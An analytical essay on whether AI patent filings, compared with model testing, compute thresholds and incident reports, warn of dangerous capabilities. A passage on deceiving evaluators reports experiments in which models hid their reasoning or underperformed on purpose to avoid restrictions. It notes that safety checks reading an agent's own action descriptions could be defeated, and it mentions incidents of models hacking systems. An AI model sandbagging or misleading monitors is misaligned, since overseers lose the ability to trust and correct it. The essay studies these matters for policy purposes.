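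Nearly all of today's leading language models are based on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers designed in 2017. Many earlier translation systems worked through a sentence one word at a time. The transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate any two words directly, however far apart they are.

Google filed its first provisional patent application on 23 May 2017, according to the European Patent Office's patent family record, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023). *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) came out 20 days later. The application became public on 29 November 2018, and the USPTO granted the first patent on 22 October 2019.

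Anyone who read AI papers could therefore learn the method more than 17 months before it appeared in a patent record. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018 and Google released BERT that October. Both models were built on the transformer, and both came out before the patent application was public.

The same application came four years before ChatGPT, which launched on 30 November 2022, but its text gave little indication of the capabilities that would follow. *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up patent that shares the original description, lists translation as the main use. It also mentions transcribing speech, summarising text, answering questions, predicting medical treatments and describing images.

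The transformer's inventors explained that computers could do more of its calculations in parallel, which made it faster to train. This property turned out to matter most, and developers later relied on it to train far larger models. But in 2018, a safety reviewer would probably have seen it as a way to save time and electricity.

### Learning to use a computer from video

In June 2022 OpenAI researchers described a way to teach a model to use a keyboard and mouse by watching videos. The difficulty is that a video shows what happened on the screen but not which keys the person pressed. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* solves this in three steps:

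1. Contractors play the game Minecraft while software records their keystrokes and mouse movements. A small model learns from these recordings to work out which action caused each change on the screen.
2. That model labels a huge collection of ordinary Minecraft videos from the internet. It can look at later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes guessing the action much easier.
3. A second model learns from the labelled videos to choose actions itself, using only what has already happened.

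After further training, the model could make diamond tools, a task that takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. OpenAI publicly described the work as a step towards "general computer-using agents".

OpenAI applied for a patent on 19 April 2023, about ten months after the paper. Robotics & Machine Learning Daily News' *Patent Issued for Using machine learning to train and use a model* (2024) reported its publication on 30 January 2024. This was one of OpenAI's accelerated patents, and it became public about nine months sooner than the 18-month rule required.

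Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and OpenAI announced its own computer-using agent in January 2025. The patent had been public for nearly nine months before the first release and almost 12 before the second, which makes this the best example of a useful warning among the three cases. PatentVest makes the warning look even earlier by saying that OpenAI filed roughly two years before computer use became a product category, but only OpenAI and the patent office could read the application for the first nine months of that time.

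The paper gave far more notice, appearing 28 months before Claude's launch, and it used plainer language. OpenAI's patent title refers to "automatic interface actions", so an official searching for "computer-using agents" could easily have missed the patent.

The patented method's contribution to the product is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Computer using agent* describes a system that looks at screenshots, reasons about what to do next, then clicks, scrolls or types. The system scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, compared with 22.0% for the previous best system and 72.4% for people. PatentVest considers the video method a foundation for such agents, but it infers this from the patent. An official who acted on the patent would have been right about the capability but might have been wrong about how OpenAI would achieve it.

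Later patents on the same subject gave no warning of these launches. The USPTO granted OpenAI a second patent with the same title in May 2025, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Bowen Baker*, a list of one inventor's patents. Anthropic received its first American patent, on an agent that operates software, in August 2025, ten months after Claude began using computers. The Best Practice's *The Secret Behind Anthropic's Agentic AI Patent* traces that patent to Adept, which also appears to be the source of Anthropic's later agent patent.

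### Sora

OpenAI announced its video generator Sora on 15 February 2024. According to PatentVest, four of the company's video patents have a priority date of 14 February. They cover inventions such as the video engine and a storyboard for directing scenes.

The 18-month rule kept the Sora applications confidential until August 2025. By then, paying customers had been able to try Sora for eight months, since its release in December 2024. OpenAI filed the application for Canvas, ChatGPT's editing pane, three days before launch, so Canvas was also available before its application was published.

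### Leads and lags compared

| | Transformer | Interface actions from video | Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public account | 12 June 2017 | June 2022 | 15 February 2024 |
| Priority date | 23 May 2017 | 19 April 2023 | 14 February 2024 |
| Patent text public | 29 November 2018 | 30 January 2024 | August 2025 |
| First grant | 22 October 2019 | 30 January 2024 | None listed by July 2026 |
| Product | ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI's agent, January 2025 | Sora, December 2024 |
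| Patent text against first account | 17 months later | 19 months later | 18 months later |
| Patent text against product | 4 years earlier | 12 months earlier | 8 months later |

In all three cases, the patent text came out about a year and a half after the developer made the work public. Three cases can't establish a rule, and these were chosen because good records exist. If a company publishes no papers and makes no announcements, its patent might be the first public account of the work.

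The results against products vary much more, and a simple calculation explains why:

warning time = time from filing to product − time from filing to publication

A patent gives outsiders an early warning only when turning the invention into a product takes longer than publishing the application. Google filed its application 66 months before ChatGPT, and publication took 18 months, which left 48 months of warning. For OpenAI's interface patent, the same intervals were 21 and nine months, which left 12 months. For Sora, they were ten and 18 months, so the application appeared eight months after Sora.

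Screening at the patent office would have gained very little time in these cases, even though its staff don't have to wait for applications to be published. The office had the transformer application 20 days before the paper, the Sora applications one day before the announcement, and the interface application ten months after the paper. No official could have processed a secrecy order in a day. Sora could still have been tested in the ten months before its release, but by then every government could learn from the announcement what to ask for.

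### How long 18 months is now

The newest applications published under the 18-month rule in early December 2026 date from early June 2025. They describe work by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that predates a series of newer models.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. If Anthropic had applied for a patent on the day of the announcement, the application would normally become public 18 months later, in October 2027. Even if the patent were granted in nine or ten months, as quickly as the fastest OpenAI grants IPKat found, it would not be published until early 2027.

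The American government reacted within two months of the announcement. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 model later in June. Under the usual rule, the public could have had warning of Mythos from a patent before April 2026 only if someone had filed it by October 2024. A filing that early is possible for a general method, such as a way of testing code, but much less likely for anything specific to a model that Anthropic was still developing.

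By the same calculation, patents will probably give less warning as development speeds up. If the time from invention to product falls from three years to one, the 18-month delay means the patent signal arrives six months after the product instead of 18 months before it.

### Five capabilities, one by one

Another way to judge patents is to list the capabilities that worry safety reviewers and look for a patent that pointed to each. The table relies mainly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's patent portfolios and on WIPO's counts. Security companies, drug makers and universities may have filed closer matches, so finding no match from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't prove that no patent existed.

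| Capability | Where it became publicly visible | Did a patent point to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer | OpenAI's video paper in 2022, then products from October 2024 | Yes, from January 2024 |
| Finding software flaws | Developers' announcements, above all Anthropic's in April 2026 | Only indirectly, through patents on writing and testing code |
| Designing proteins | Scientific papers | Yes for the field as a whole, but the counts don't single out an invention |
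| Deceiving evaluators | Tests of finished models | No direct pointer in OpenAI's portfolio, though some patents describe safeguards it could defeat |
| Doing AI research | Papers and benchmarks | Only for some of the parts |

Operating a computer is the clearest success for patents, but it was also the easiest capability to follow without them, because an official who read technology news would have known about it. When Claude's version launched, *Claude Controls Computers* described several companies competing to build the same thing. Microsoft had recently released a tool for identifying buttons and windows in screenshots, and Adept had built its whole business around the idea.

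The ability to find software flaws is harder to trace. Google reported in November 2024 that an AI agent had found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, so the capability existed before 2026, though on a smaller scale. OpenAI's nearest patents cover models that write programs, run them and learn from the results. Those skills are as useful for building a spreadsheet as for finding flaws. A reviewer who flagged them would have flagged most AI programming work, and in this case would have flagged the wrong company.

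A technique patented for one capability can also contribute to another that a patent classifier would miss. Standard Intelligence, an AI company, trained a computer-using model called FDM-1 on screen recordings labelled by a method much like the one in OpenAI's patent. The company says the model is unusually good at "fuzzing", trying many unexpected inputs or actions to make software fail, and showed it finding a bug in a mock banking app. Someone classifying OpenAI's patent in 2024 would have had little reason to put it under hacking.

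Protein design is the only capability on the list that comes close to having its own patent statistics. WIPO counts generative AI patent families that deal with molecules, genes and proteins, and found 523 published in 2023, 397 in 2024 and 766 in 2025. An official looking at the 2024 figure would have seen a 24% fall, but the count rose 93% the next year.

The fall is weak evidence of what biologists were doing in 2024, because under the 18-month rule most families first published that year date from roughly mid-2022 to mid-2023. Academic groups were making rapid progress during those months. For example, the University of Washington's RFdiffusion, a program that designs new proteins with the same kind of model used to generate images, appeared as a preprint in December 2022.

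WIPO's category also mixes harmless and worrying work. It covers drug discovery as well as protein design, so a reviewer can't tell from the total whether anyone was working on toxins. The category's share of all generative AI patent families fell from about 3.7% in 2023 to 2.0% in 2025, mainly because language model families grew so fast. If biologists increasingly use general-purpose models for this work, as audio companies seem to have done for speech, some of it may be counted in other categories.

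Deceiving evaluators is at the opposite extreme, since no company would want to sell it. A model might, for instance, hide its reasoning or do badly on purpose when a high score would lead to restrictions. In December 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that several leading models did such things in experiments that put them in situations where deception was useful. The research involved no product to describe in a patent and nothing to protect with one.

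Two of OpenAI's patent applications describe features relevant to testing for deception. One covers a reasoning model that works through a problem privately and then discards the reasoning, while a cheaper model writes the summary that users see. The other covers an agent whose safety check reads the agent's own description of what it is about to do and blocks dangerous actions. Both give testers reason to ask whether anyone would notice if the summary or the description were misleading, but neither provides evidence that a model deceives.

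The ability to automate AI research combines several skills, which makes it hard to find in a patent search. In August 2024 Sakana AI published a system that generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers about them, and benchmarks for machine-learning research appeared the same year. OpenAI's patent portfolio contains several relevant parts, including the loop that turns test results into training data and a shared workspace in which agents coordinate without a central manager. PatentVest links these to products for programming and teamwork, so a reviewer would have to imagine how they could be combined to do AI research. The reviewer would still not know whether the underlying model was good enough to make the combination work.

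### Why some capabilities have no description to search

A patent application has to describe something its inventors already understand. A developer that improves a model only by scaling up a familiar method has nothing new to patent. If it patented the method years earlier, that patent can't describe abilities that nobody knew about at the time.

The transformer, for example, couldn't automate hacking in 2017, so its inventors at Google had no reason to hide that possibility. Automated hacking became possible only after other people trained much larger models on much more data and added new kinds of training and tools. Even someone who fully understood the network from the 2018 application could not have worked out what models based on it would do eight years later.

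Other capabilities exist for some time before anyone finds them. A model may be able to exploit a certain kind of flaw on the day its training ends, but the developer learns this only when a tester asks the model to try. The developer could then apply for a patent on a specific way of using the model to find flaws. The 18-month delay before publication would start with that application, after the discovery that a reviewer wanted to hear about.

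Patents therefore work best for capabilities that somebody set out to build, such as computer use and protein design. Deception fits that description badly, and flaw-finding fits it only some of the time. Tarn built its flaw-finding program deliberately and could describe it, but a general-purpose model can become good at finding flaws as a result of becoming good at programming.

### Reviews that start with the model

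Governments have begun to use triggers that depend on the AI system itself. The most direct American example is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos alarmed officials and helped bring about the order, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer a model for this assessment while still developing it. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they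 release it to other trusted partners.

News reports, including Prairie Public's, described this as 30 days before public release. Under the order's wording, the test comes earlier, because a developer may give selected partners access well before the public. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.

A test like this can catch a capability that emerged from scale, because the examiners observe what the model does and don't need to know how the developer trained it. If a developer filed a patent application on the day a 30-day review began and released the model as soon as the review ended, the public would normally wait another 17 months to read it.

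In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Merve Hickok (2026) of the Center for AI and Digital Policy points out that the order depends on developers choosing to take part, keeps the threshold secret, and covers only cyber risks. A model that helped design toxins but was poor at hacking would therefore fall outside it.

People now disagree about how voluntary the system is. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and officials approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without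 a law. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the events support at least part of its argument. A developer that had seen Anthropic lose access to its market would hesitate to refuse a government request.

The detailed framework remained unpublished for months. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the administration had finished it but gave no details. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote on 13 October that it was still unpublished and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the government's civilian testing centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader, and had a budget of $10 million a year.

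Patents have one clear advantage over the NSA's tests. Journalists, university researchers and foreign governments can read a published application, but they can't see a model's test scores.

### The European threshold

The European Union uses computing power as its main trigger. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and then reduce any risks it finds. If serious incidents occur, the developer must report them.

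A compute threshold catches the case where patents are least useful, in which a developer makes an old method much more powerful by scaling it up. The threshold applies even if the developer has invented nothing and doesn't know what the model will be able to do. It can also work before training ends, because a developer usually knows in advance roughly how much computing power it will use.

The threshold would miss Tarn because Tarn built its program around a model that another company trained, and so performs almost none of the calculations that the law counts. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the capabilities equivalent, but the designation still covers only the model, not the software around it. A patent search could in principle find Tarn.

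LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems. The Act treats a model as a component of a system and places different duties on model providers and system providers. A developer whose unreleased model misbehaved during an internal test could therefore dispute whether it had anything to report.

### What incident reports add

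Some developers report incidents anyway. By September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed several cases of AI hacking. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* linked to a report on one it called the fourth of its kind. The Center for American Progress also refers to many recent disclosures of models hacking other systems.

An incident report can describe behaviour that nobody designed or thought to test. For example, a model may have had internet access by mistake, or an agent may have treated an ordinary instruction as permission to do something dangerous. Such details are specific to one model, its tools and the day of the incident, so a patent application would not contain them.

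However, reports arrive after the event, and a developer that isn't legally required to report can choose what to reveal. A company with good monitoring may look worse than one that never notices its own incidents. Outside auditing could reduce this problem. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also promised controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The agreement is two days old at the time of writing, so there are no results yet.

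### Where patents still have something to add

These three triggers apply mainly to the largest general-purpose models and the companies that train them. Patents can cover products and equipment less closely connected to those models and companies.

Specialised software is the most important case. A security company, a drug designer or a maker of industrial robots may take a model that passed every official test and add tools that make it much more dangerous. The original developer might never find out, especially if the model's weights are public. If the company applied for a patent, the application could describe the tools and how they work together.

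Patents can also reveal work on chips. PatentVest identifies one hardware invention that OpenAI developed itself, a way to connect a processor to more memory than the usual distance limits allow. Small relay chips inside the package clean up the electrical signal and pass it on. Testing OpenAI's models would not reveal this design, although it could help the company train or run larger ones. The patent data gave only modest early warning, because the press had been reporting OpenAI's interest in making its own chips since 2023.

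The patents OpenAI bought from Rain include a design for AI chips that survive radiation. Protecting a chip's stored values normally requires two or three times as much extra area. Rain's method protects a small compressed copy and rebuilds the rest from it, which cuts the extra area to 10–20%. PatentVest suggests the design could be used in satellites and defence. An official concerned with military AI would find this information useful, and no model evaluation would have revealed it.

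The study of computer-vision patents showed that surveillance tools are a similar case. A camera that identifies people in a crowd may use too little computing power to cross any legal threshold and may have no hacking ability.

Testers can also learn from patents how a safeguard works. OpenAI's patent on customised assistants describes an automated evaluator that checks whether each new assistant follows company policy before it goes live. A tester could then build a set of harmful assistants and see how many got through. Patents can be useful in this way even if they are published after the product launches, because a safeguard is worth testing for as long as people rely on it.

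### Testing patent flags against the past

Researchers could use old data to test whether patent monitoring would work in practice. They would choose a set of dated capability events and, for each one, take only the documents that were public 6, 12 and 24 months earlier. They would then rank the inventions by how much they seemed to deserve a safety review and check whether any near the top were relevant to the event.

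The cases above allow a rough first step, which is to check whether the relevant patent was even there to find:

| Event | Relevant patent | 24 months before | 12 months before | 6 months before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Google's attention patent | Public | Public | Public |
| Sora's announcement, February 2024 | OpenAI's video patents | Not filed | Not filed | Not filed |
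| Claude's computer use, October 2024 | OpenAI's interface patent | Not filed | Confidential | Public |
| OpenAI's agent, January 2025 | OpenAI's interface patent | Not filed | Confidential | Public |

For OpenAI's agent, the 12-month list would have missed the patent by a week. The video paper was public on all the dates for both computer-use launches, so a monitor that read papers could have found it each time.

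This table makes patents look too useful, because it starts with documents already known to be relevant. In a real test, researchers would have to find those documents among hundreds of thousands of others without hindsight. This is difficult because patent records change. The attention patent's family now contains more than 60 documents from around the world, which would make it stand out in any ranking by international filing, but at the end of 2018 it contained only a handful. Classification codes have changed too. An American patent from 2020 in the family has a code for combinations of neural networks, while the European record lists newer codes that date from 2023. Researchers would have to restore each record, including its citations and owners, to how it was at the time.

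The people or programs doing the ranking must also have no information about what happened afterwards. A language model trained in 2026 has thousands of articles about the transformer in its training data and would put Google's application at the top for that reason alone. One solution is to use an older model whose training data end before the date of the list. Another is to set a ranking formula using events up to 2022 and test it only on later events.

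The researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as a hit. For example, OpenAI's patents on testing code concern a skill related to what Anthropic's Mythos can do, but they would have led an official to the wrong company. A strict rule would require the flag to identify both the capability and a developer that later demonstrated it, while a looser rule would require only the capability. Reporting the results under both rules would show how much they depend on that choice.

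Suppose the test covers 20 events, and the monitor may flag 200 inventions before each one. If it finds a relevant invention for ten of the events, its recall is 50%. With so few events, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If 25 of the 4,000 flags were relevant, precision would be 0.6%. Some of the other 3,975 flags might point to real dangers that hadn't yet caused an event, so the researchers should follow a sample of them for several years before calling them all false alarms.

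A score of 50% should be judged against what a government could learn by reading AI papers, following company announcements and testing the newest models from the best-known developers, all of which it should be doing anyway. Picking patents at random is too weak a comparison, because it would almost never find anything and no government would do it. If the other methods had already warned of nine of the ten events, patents would have added one. The number of events added, set against the hours spent reading 4,000 flags, is the best measure of what patent monitoring is worth.

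The choice of events matters for the same reason. A list of famous launches by OpenAI and Anthropic would favour announcements and model tests over patents. A fair list would also include specialised hacking tools, chips and surveillance systems from companies that few people were watching, since patents are most likely to add information there.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this test. In the nearest studies, the USPTO's researchers tested whether their classifier could recognise AI, and Triulzi and colleagues tested whether citations could predict how fast a technology improves. Neither study ranked inventions by danger before a known event. Researchers could also run the test forwards by ranking today's public patents, sealing the list, and comparing it with what AI systems turn out to do. That would remove the problem of hindsight, and the first six-month results would be ready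 by June 2027.
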